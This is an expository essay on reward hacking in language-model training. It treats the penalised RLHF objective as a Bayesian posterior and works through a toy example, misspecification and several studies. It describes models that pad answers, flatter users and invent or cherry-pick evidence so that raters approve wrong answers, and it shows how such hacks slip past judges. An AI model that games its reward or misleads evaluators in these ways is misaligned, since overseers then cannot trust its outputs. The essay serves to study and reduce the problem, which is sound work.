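# What reward hacking means when reward is treated as a likelihood rather than a goal

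## Reward as a goal and reward as a likelihood

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the reward used to train it but lacks the quality its designers wanted the reward to measure. People usually explain this in terms of goals: training taught the system to pursue the reward, which differed from what the designers cared about. For large language models, another explanation fits the same mathematics. Under the standard training objective, the best attainable result is exactly a Bayesian update, which revises initial beliefs in the light of evidence. The model before training supplies the initial beliefs, and the reward supplies the evidence. Reward hacking is then a faulty update, and one can ask which part of the update caused the fault.

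### Language models, reward models and the penalty

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example of the output at this stage from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model by Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly names George W. Bush, but it then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and an executive order on faith-based organisations, so the text is useless as an answer.

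Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into an assistant. Lambert describes three steps. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers. The language model just before this third step is the base model, written π0.

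The preferences are usually choices: a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To get from choices to scores, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(y) and r(y′) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this more intuitively as adjusting the predicted win rates until they match the human ones. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. The gap r(y) − r(y′) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks y over y′. A gap of 1 means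 that y wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The fitted score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true value, which is the quality the designers wanted. The two can differ in many ways. Raters disagree with each other. Two annotators agreed on 68% of comparisons in one early RLHF project and 72% in another. Length is a well-documented case. A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and a language model trained on that score then pads its answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists this length inflation among the known forms of reward hacking, along with sycophancy, which is telling users what they would like to hear. In both cases, the answers have surface features that the reward model cannot distinguish from quality.

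Developers do not let the language model chase the score freely. They charge it for moving away from the base model, and they measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x)).

The sum runs over all possible answers x. It is the average, over answers that the new model π writes, of the log of how much likelier the new model makes them than the base model did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Training then aims to maximise

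J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β KL(π, π0),

where the positive number β sets the price of movement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual statistical reason for the charge: it keeps the language model near the region where the reward model learned its scores and where the prose is known to be decent.

For mathematics and programming, developers often compute r with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is right or the tests pass, instead of taking it from human raters. The objective is the same in both cases.

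### The optimum is a posterior

What would a perfect optimiser arrive at? Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, works it out in a few lines. Fix a prompt. The unknowns are the probabilities π(x), one for each answer, and they must add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the textbook device for maximising under a constraint, takes care of that condition. One adds λ(1 − Σ π(x)) to J and sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

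r(x) − β(log(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log(π(x)/π0(x)) = r(x)/β − (λ + β)/β.

The last term is the same for every answer. Exponentiating turns it into a constant factor, and because the probabilities have to sum to one, the factor can only be 1/Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β). So the best distribution, written q, is

q(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

J is strictly concave, so it has a single peak. At that peak, each answer's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the base model gave an answer probability zero, it stays at zero whatever its reward.

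Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales to get the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood, and the ideal trained model as the posterior.

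A likelihood requires evidence, but no one has observed anything in the ordinary sense. An approach called control as inference, from an older literature on choosing actions for robots and other machines, invents an observation to serve as the evidence. Levine (2018) gives the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, and credits versions of the idea to Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen in the decade before. Levine adds to each step of a plan a variable O that equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and stipulates that the probability of O = 1 is exp(r). One then supposes that every O equals 1 and asks which actions probably led there. Levine admits that the stipulation may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by the posterior it produces.

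Levine's machines act in a world that may respond at random. Conditioning on success then means partly assuming good luck, so the inferred plan can be reckless. Text generation mostly avoids this problem because adding a token to a sentence has only one possible result, the longer sentence. For a model that writes an answer and stops, the optimum therefore matches the posterior exactly.

For language models the invented observation, the optimality event, is "this output is optimal", and it has probability exp(r(x)/β) given output x. A probability cannot exceed one, so Korbak and colleagues assume rewards of zero or less, and Hahami and colleagues shift the reward until its highest value is zero. The shift is harmless, because a constant added to every reward cancels against Z. (A reward with no upper limit has no such shift, and then the story about an event is only a manner of speaking.)

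Sometimes the event is real, as in Korbak and colleagues' example where r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the posterior is the base model's distribution over text given that the text is inoffensive. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't correspond to such a clearly defined event, and Fan uses the more cautious term "pseudo-likelihood". It is debatable whether such a score counts as evidence, but the algebra holds either way.

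The event also gives a way to sample from the posterior without training. We draw an answer from the base model and keep it with probability exp(r(x)/β), after the shift. Otherwise we discard it and draw again. The answers we keep follow q exactly. This procedure is a filter, and hardly anyone would describe it as pursuing anything.

One more step connects the posterior to training as developers actually do it. Rearranged, the formula for q reads r(x) = β log(q(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r(x) in the objective and the terms in π0 cancel, which leaves

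J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, q).

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to the posterior. The divergence in the penalty is a different one, from the trained model to the base model. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a lemma that a model's shortfall from the best possible J is β times its KL divergence to the posterior. Statisticians have long used this kind of minimisation, called variational inference, to approximate posteriors that are hard to compute. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradients agree as well, so an exact gradient step that raises the penalised reward also lowers the divergence to the posterior.

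### What the reward is on each reading

The two descriptions have the same objective, optimum and gradient, so measuring these cannot give a reason to prefer either description. They differ in what the parts of the objective mean, and therefore in what counts as a fault.

When the reward is treated as a goal, the model should maximise it, and the penalty is a restraint that one would drop if the reward were trustworthy. When the reward is treated as a likelihood, it is evidence about which of the base model's outputs are wanted. The penalty then brings the prior into the answer rather than restraining the model, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts.

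Korbak and colleagues give two arguments for the likelihood reading. The first is that when the penalty weight β goes to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or shares it among a few that tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. As evidence, they cite loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing and code. The second argument is that maximising reward without the penalty ruins language models, while methods that match a target distribution without using reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution.

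This is a good argument for keeping the penalty, but a weaker one for the claim that rewards are evidence. Someone who treats reward as a goal can reply that the reward should include variety if people want it, and that many tasks need only one excellent answer. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may be true of translation and summarisation, though they add that a full distribution is still useful, for instance to show how uncertain a model is.

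The paper's more durable contribution is to separate modelling, which means choosing a target distribution, from inference, which means sampling from it. Modelling covers the prior, the reward, the value of β and the form of the likelihood, which need not be an exponential. If the only requirement is that a dialogue system never swear, the likelihood can be zero for every text that contains a curse word and one for every other text. The posterior is then the base model with the texts that contain curse words removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Inference covers reinforcement learning, the filter described above, and other methods that change how a model generates text without changing its weights.

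A trained model can produce reward hacks because the target posterior is wrong or because training failed to match it. If the posterior gives hacks a high probability, the target is wrong, and a better optimiser or more computing power will bring the model closer to that wrong target. If the posterior gives hacks little probability and the trained model produces them anyway, the training is at fault and the target may be fine. Trained models do miss the posterior, sometimes by a lot, so both explanations are possible.

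### Three answers

To illustrate the modelling half, suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, one good, one mediocre and one a hack. The hack might be a long, confident, false answer that raters like. The base model gives the good, mediocre and hack answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3, in the same order. Their true values are 1, 0 and −1, since a convincing falsehood is worse than a mediocre answer.

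At β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.50 × exp(1) = 1.36 for the good answer, 0.49 × exp(0) = 0.49 for the mediocre one and 0.01 × exp(3) = 0.20 for the hack. Their sum is Z = 2.05, and dividing each weight by Z gives its posterior probability. The same calculation works for other values of β.

| | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
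| β = 2 | 61% | 36% | 3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 6% | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 |

The proxy reward rises steadily down the table, while the true value rises, levels off and then falls sharply. The true value peaks at about 0.59, near β = 1.4, and by β = 0.5 the trained model is worse than the starting model. At first, most of the probability that moves goes from the mediocre answer to the good one, as intended. Once the mediocre answer has little probability left, probability moves from the good answer to the hack.

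The filter explains the 49%. The hack has the top reward, so after the shift it always passes. At β = 0.5, the good answer passes with probability exp(−4), or about 1 in 55. The base model writes the good answer fifty times as often as the hack, so good answers get through the filter nearly as often as hacks do.

This example consists of three numbers reweighted by three others. It contains nothing that could have learned to want the hack, which is how the goal reading would describe the result. Yet it still produces the characteristic curve of reward hacking, in which the proxy rises while the true value rises and then falls. The curve therefore doesn't require goals, though this doesn't show that real models lack them.

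### What decides whether true value rises

The rise and fall have an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, prove it for any reward and any measure of quality. Write V(x) for the true value of an answer and w(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z for the normalised likelihood, the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability. The expected true value after the update is the base model's average of w(x)V(x). The average of w(x) alone under the base model is one, because the new probabilities must sum to one. Therefore

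change in expected true value = average of wV − (average of w) × (average of V) = Cov(V, w),

where the averages and the covariance are all under the base model. True value rises if the answers that the update boosts tend to be the better ones, and falls if they tend to be worse.

If V is replaced by the proxy reward, the covariance can't be negative, because w rises whenever r does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in proxy reward equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base model and the posterior, one in each direction. In the toy case at β = 1, that sum is 0.43, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.53 to 0.96. The proxy reward therefore always improves at the optimum, so a developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning.

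The change in average true value depends on its covariance with w, not with r. In the base model of the toy case, proxy reward and true value have a correlation of 0.73. At β = 0.5, however, the covariance of true value with w is −0.53, which is exactly the drop in average true value from 0.49 to −0.04. The hack contributes −0.72 to this covariance, and the other two answers together contribute +0.19. The hack is only one answer in a hundred, but it outweighs the rest because the exponential multiplies its probability by 49. The correlation mostly describes the base model's common answers, while at small β the result depends mostly on the answers with the highest proxy reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a related result from economics, that this exponential tilting can amplify the errors of a reward that is out of line with true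 quality.

Everything in the formula can be measured on the base model, so a developer can estimate the effect of the update before training. The estimate requires a batch of the base model's answers, with a proxy score and a trustworthy judgement of quality for each. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using this estimate to choose between candidate reward models. They tested the estimator for the simpler case of predicting the gain in the training reward, on a small summarising model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were typically enough, though the estimate converged more slowly at small β.

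In the toy case, 37% of batches of a hundred answers would not contain the hack. A developer with such a batch would forecast a true value of about 0.88 at β = 0.5, when the actual value is −0.04. The method is therefore least reliable where hacking is worst, although it takes little compute and is exact in principle.

### The log-odds line

Dividing the posterior probability of the hack by that of the good answer removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves something very simple:

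log(q(hack)/q(good)) = log(π0(hack)/π0(good)) + (1/β) × (r(hack) − r(good)).

This is a straight line as a function of 1/β. The intercept is the log-odds in the prior, and the slope is the difference in reward. In the toy case, the intercept is log(0.01/0.50) = −3.9 and the slope is 2. At β = 1 the log-odds are −1.9, so the good answer is almost seven times as likely as the other. The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.51, where the line crosses zero.

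GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same relation for any pair of answers and confirm it in a small simulation. Two high-reward regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one had a log probability 1.9 lower in the reference distribution. The formula gives a tie at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the preference flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A single trained model gives at best one point on the line, which is not enough to determine both slope and intercept. A developer who finds that hacks and good answers are equally common cannot tell from this alone how much is due to the reward and how much to the base model. Training at several values of β separates the two, but someone still has to judge the answers to know whether the slope is right.

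With the line in hand, the ways for the update to go wrong come down to three.

The slope can have the wrong sign. In the toy case, the proxy scores the hack 2 above the good answer, but its true value is 2 below. The likelihood is wrong, and β only controls how far the update moves along the line. A large β keeps the update near the left end, where the prior still dominates, and a small β lets it move further in the wrong direction. Correcting the error requires changing the reward.

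The slope can be too steep, so that the update moves further than the evidence warrants even though the reward favors the better answer more often than not. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an update at β = 1 multiplies the prior odds of one answer over another by the odds that a rater would prefer it. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by the square of those odds, as though a second, independent rater had agreed. If a reward model ranks a certain kind of pair correctly seven times in ten, that justifies a shift in log-odds of about 0.85. A reward gap of 2 at β = 0.5 produces a shift of 4, a factor of 55, and in three cases out of ten that shift favors the worse answer. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by more than 10^43. No reward model is accurate enough to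 justify that. Tempering corrects the problem by raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that it moves the posterior less. Raising β does this, and so does shrinking all the rewards by a common factor, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula.

The intercept can also be bad. If nine percentage points of probability move from the mediocre answer to the hack in the toy case, the base model writes the hack 10% of the time. With the reward unchanged, the intercept rises from −3.9 to −1.6 and the tie moves from β = 0.51 to β = 1.24. At β = 1, where the original update did some good, the expected true value is now −0.17. The extreme case is a reward that gives both answers the same score, such as a test suite that passes both an honest program and one written only to satisfy the tests. The slope is then zero, and at every β the posterior keeps the base model's ratio of honest programs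 to cheats.

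## A reward that measures the wrong thing

A likelihood is the probability of a particular event. The designers of a language model would like that event to be "this answer is good", but they can only collect data on events like "a rater preferred this answer" or "the program passed the tests", so the update conditions on those instead. If the recorded event doesn't always coincide with the answer being good, the trained model can be wrong even when every step of the update is correct.

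In the three-answer example, the log-odds of the hack against the good answer are −3.9 + 2/β under the proxy reward, and would be −3.9 − 2/β under the true values. Any positive β therefore raises the log-odds above the base model's −3.9 under the proxy, when the true values would lower them. Even at β = 10, where training changes very little, the hack's odds against the good answer rise by 22%, and its own probability goes from 1% to 1.3%. A negative β would make the hack less likely, but it would also reverse the proxy's correct ranking of the good answer above the mediocre one. At β = −1, the good answer falls from 50% to 27% and the mediocre one becomes the most likely. Changing β can't correct the error because only one of the three scores is wrong, and β rescales them all equally.

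### More feedback of the same kind

Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model fit the raters better, but it doesn't correct the raters' errors. This fitting is a separate step from reweighting the base model. Suppose raters pick the hack over the good answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. With a hundred comparisons of this pair, the estimated gap is 2, give or take 0.3. With ten thousand, the margin shrinks to 0.03. The gap in true value is −2, and more comparisons from these raters would not move the estimate toward it.

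Statisticians have a general theory of this. They call a model misspecified when it does not contain the process that produced the data. Let p0 be the real distribution of the observations, and let pθ be the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum with one term per observation. After n independent observations, the evidence has shifted the log-odds of θ1 over θ2 by roughly

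n × (KL(p0, pθ2) − KL(p0, pθ1)).

The hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the truth wins, and its lead grows exponentially with n. The formula compares the hypotheses only with each other, so the winner can be far from the truth.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain more than one hypothesis, and that it need not settle down within that set. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two hypotheses, that heads comes up a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "three quarters" by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, it would not be unusual to have 100 more heads than tails, which makes the odds 3^100 to one. If tails later lead by 100, the odds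 are 3^100 to one in favour of "a quarter".

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior also gathers around the closest available hypotheses in models with infinitely many parameters. This matters here because reward models are large neural networks, and one might hope that size alone would protect them from misspecification. For smaller models, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that the posterior is roughly a bell curve centred on the closest hypothesis, but that its width can be badly wrong. In the paper's example, the model assumes that the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, a nominal 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time.

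For a reward model, "closest" means closest in predicting what raters choose. Suppose the designers assume that raters choose by true value V, but raters actually choose by V + b, where b is how much confident prose sways them. (In the three-answer example, b is 4 for the hack and 0 for the other two.) A flexible reward model will learn V + b exactly. Its divergence from the raters' choices will then be zero, and it will pass every test on comparisons held back from training. The raters' choices can't reveal that the designers were wrong to assume b is zero, because people who sincerely valued confident falsehoods would make the same choices.

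Adding raters doesn't help either, unless their biases differ. Independent biases average out, but shared ones remain, and checking whether raters agree won't reveal them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may shift what a whole pool of annotators rewards. This is a hypothesis with no data behind it yet, but the paper's statistical point holds for any bias that raters share. Some labels may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. That looks more like noise than bias, and more data would average it out, but the average could still reflect whatever happened to catch the raters' attention.

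### Approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often raters approved a model's answers and how often those answers were correct, to see how far apart the two are in practice. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for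 each argument and ten for each program.

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The human judgements changed a good deal:

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
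| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. Raters reported that the arguments contained invented or cherry-picked evidence and that the programs were harder to read.

In the programming task, passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human approval, compared with only 0.49 for full correctness. A reward for passing those two tests was therefore a better likelihood for "a rater approves" than a reward for full correctness.

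Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published a critique in 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they fault the experiment. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The language model received only a short piece of the passage, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model (Llama 3.1) and room for it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they removed the passages from this new set-up, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return. The gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the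 passage, while something else about the new set-up stopped the hacking.

This seriously weakens the 2024 result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the critics didn't repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. They didn't rerun the programming task, but they found that about a third of its problem statements had been cut short and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

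The two experiments fit the likelihood reading fairly well. A reward model without the passage can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. It gives equally fluent arguments equal scores, so training keeps the base model's ratio of right to wrong and only shifts probability towards fluent arguments, which is roughly what happened. When the reward model has the passage, its score can carry information about correctness, and correctness improves. The human judges had the passage, but only three minutes to read about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour.

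In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a bias passes from raters to the trained model. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward scores those answers higher too. By the covariance formula, training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the base model's answers that agree than among those that correct. At large β, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. At small β, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and the gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration tried.

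Shapira and colleagues add that a base model that is confident in correct answers rarely agrees with falsehoods, and so largely avoids the problem. This is true under mild optimization pressure, but when β is small, even a rare fault can dominate the output, as the hack does in the three-answer example.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Every reward is wrong somewhere, so it helps to know which errors matter. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures each answer's true quality by its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward is assumed to shuffle these ranks, giving out the same set of scores but to the wrong answers. Under this assumption, the KL divergence from the base model depends only on β, so a good proxy and a bad one move the model equally far at the same β. The expected true rank after training does depend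 on the proxy. It is an average of the answers' true ranks, in which an answer with proxy score u has a weight proportional to exp(u/β).

At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries 0.7%. A perfect proxy gives an expected rank of 0.90, which is also the chance of beating a random answer from the base model. Reversing the proxy's ranking of the bottom half leaves that chance at 0.90 after rounding, but reversing the top half instead lowers it to 0.60. With the top half reversed and β close to zero, the chance falls to 0.50, which is no better than the base model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers.

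The theorem assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores. Length bias breaks this assumption by giving equally good answers different scores based on their length. The exponential weighting still applies, but the exact figures don't.

A base model rarely writes excellent answers, so there are few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues used excellent answers from stronger models to write rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers to a prompt, identified what distinguished them and added that to the rubric. A smaller model then checked each new answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On medical prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate against a stronger model of the same size of 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong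 answers. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline.

The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing high-quality answers. On pairs of these answers, they agreed with the judge 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. On weaker pairs, they agreed 69.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the judge. This was deliberate, since it removes any mismatch between the standards used in the reward and the test, but if GPT-4.1 tends to reward some bad feature, both would count that feature as quality. Scores on a separate medical benchmark, with criteria from experts, are better evidence of real improvement, and they rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

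### Modelling what else raters respond to

If raters respond to length as well as quality, one can put length into the model:

log-odds that a rater prefers y to y′ = V(y) − V(y′) + c × (length of y − length of y′).

Developers fit V and c together and then train the language model on V alone. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 70% of the time, the length term absorbs that 0.85 of log-odds and keeps it out of V. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that gives the reward model two outputs to separate length from preference in this way. Shapira and colleagues similarly derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the base model's level.

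These corrections require someone to identify and measure the feature that distorts the reward, and data in which that feature varies separately from quality. If the longer answer in every comparison is also the better one, many combinations of V and c fit the data equally well.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to reduce reward hacking without specifying the incidental features in advance. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of non-negative hidden factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with the same weights for all answers. Prior distributions favour lists with few active factors and weights that are mostly near zero. They hope that quality needs only a few factors and that the priors will remove incidental ones such as length.

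One test used comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary reward model picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below chance, and its scores correlated with length at 0.488. The new reward model cut that correlation to 0.123, even though it has no variable for length. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from a chat model trained on a reward of this kind and from the original chat model. They preferred the trained model in 51% of judgements and the original in 31%.

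The paper reports an average benchmark gain of 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but the individual scores average to a gain of about 7.5. Nearly all of that gain comes from two tests, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension, and several other scores fell.

A deeper limit is that the prior removes only factors that the model doesn't need to predict the raters' choices. If raters reliably fall for confident falsehoods, confidence predicts their choices well, so a sparse model will tend to keep it. Miao and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it discards only the information in an answer that doesn't help predict the preference label. Both methods can remove accidental patterns in the data, but neither can distinguish a bias that the raters really have from a preference.

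### Judging the trained model's own answers

Bayesian statisticians often test a fitted model with a posterior predictive check, in which they simulate data from the model and compare them with real data. The equivalent for a language model is to sample answers from the trained model, have people judge them afresh, and compare those judgments with the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of this as the standard remedy for overoptimisation, in which developers periodically collect new human feedback and update the reward model. They also describe it as costly and slow.

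Sampling the trained model is a much more sensitive test than sampling the base model. In the three-answer example, a hundred answers from the base model can easily miss the hack, but after training at β = 0.5, a sample of ten would miss it only about once in a thousand tries. Training makes the answers that the reward overrates more common, so they are easier to find, provided that the judge can recognise them.

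Such checks fail when the judge shares the reward's blind spot. Suppose the judge accepts 65% of hacks, as raters in one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups did with wrong answers. A sample of ten then raises no alarm 15% of the time. A judge with exactly the reward's blind spot will never raise an alarm, and will confirm the prediction that hacks beat good answers in 88% of comparisons. Fresh feedback from the same kind of rater corrects a reward model that has misjudged what raters like, but it doesn't correct the raters' own errors. To catch those, the judge needs something the original raters lacked, such as more time, the source document or a full set of tests.

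Miao and colleagues automate part of the check. They compare the trained model's answers with the base model's in the reward model's internal representation, and flag any that would be very unusual for the base model. The share of flagged answers measures how bad the hacking is, and developers can stop training when it climbs. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers. But the researchers used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers, so any hack it failed to detect would not have counted. The method would also miss hacks that the base model already produces often.

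### Inferring what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), starts from a different observation. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the reward says little about any others. One should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true value, and infer the true value by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is a model of the designer:

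P(designer writes r, given true value V) ∝ exp(α × expected V of the behaviour that r produces in the situations the designer considered).

A large α describes a careful designer, who nearly always writes a reward that works well in those situations. The paper's example is a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thought about lava, so the written reward doesn't penalise it. The lava score made no difference to behaviour in the designer's test terrain, so the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before seeing the reward. In the simulations, a robot that planned cautiously under this uncertainty avoided the lava far more reliably than one that maximised the written reward.

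The same inference would also fix the three-answer example if the hack had never come up while the designers were building the reward. Its score of 3 would then be an accident of extrapolation. Suppose we would have expected such an answer to be worth about as much as a mediocre one before seeing any reward. Replacing the 3 with 0 and updating at β = 0.5 gives the good answer a probability of 88% and the hack 0.2%. This raises the expected true value from −0.04 under the original score to 0.88.

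Doing this for a real language model requires knowing which answers the designers or raters considered. The set of comparisons used to fit the reward model is a reasonable record of that. The computation is harder, because normalising the likelihood means working out what behaviour would have resulted from every other reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate this even for small simulated worlds. The true value must also be among the hypotheses, or the inference will settle on the nearest wrong one, as Berk's theorem implies.

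The problem is much worse when raters did see the hack and liked it. If they compared it with good answers and chose it 88% of the time, that counts as strong evidence under inverse reward design that the hack is valuable. The inference can allow for fallible raters only with an estimate of how they err, which has to come from answers whose quality is known independently. Wen and colleagues, for example, used reading questions that other annotators had settled without a time limit.

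## A reward that is trusted too much

A reward that usually favours the better answer can still do damage if the update treats its scores as stronger evidence than they are. The trained model improves for a while, then gets worse. Researchers had often noticed this pattern before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully.

### The rise and fall of the true score

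Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much. They defined its score as the true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

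Under both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of KL(π, π0), the gain in true score was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and it predicted the results well.

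Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from training than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The true score can also rise and then fall under direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true score. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

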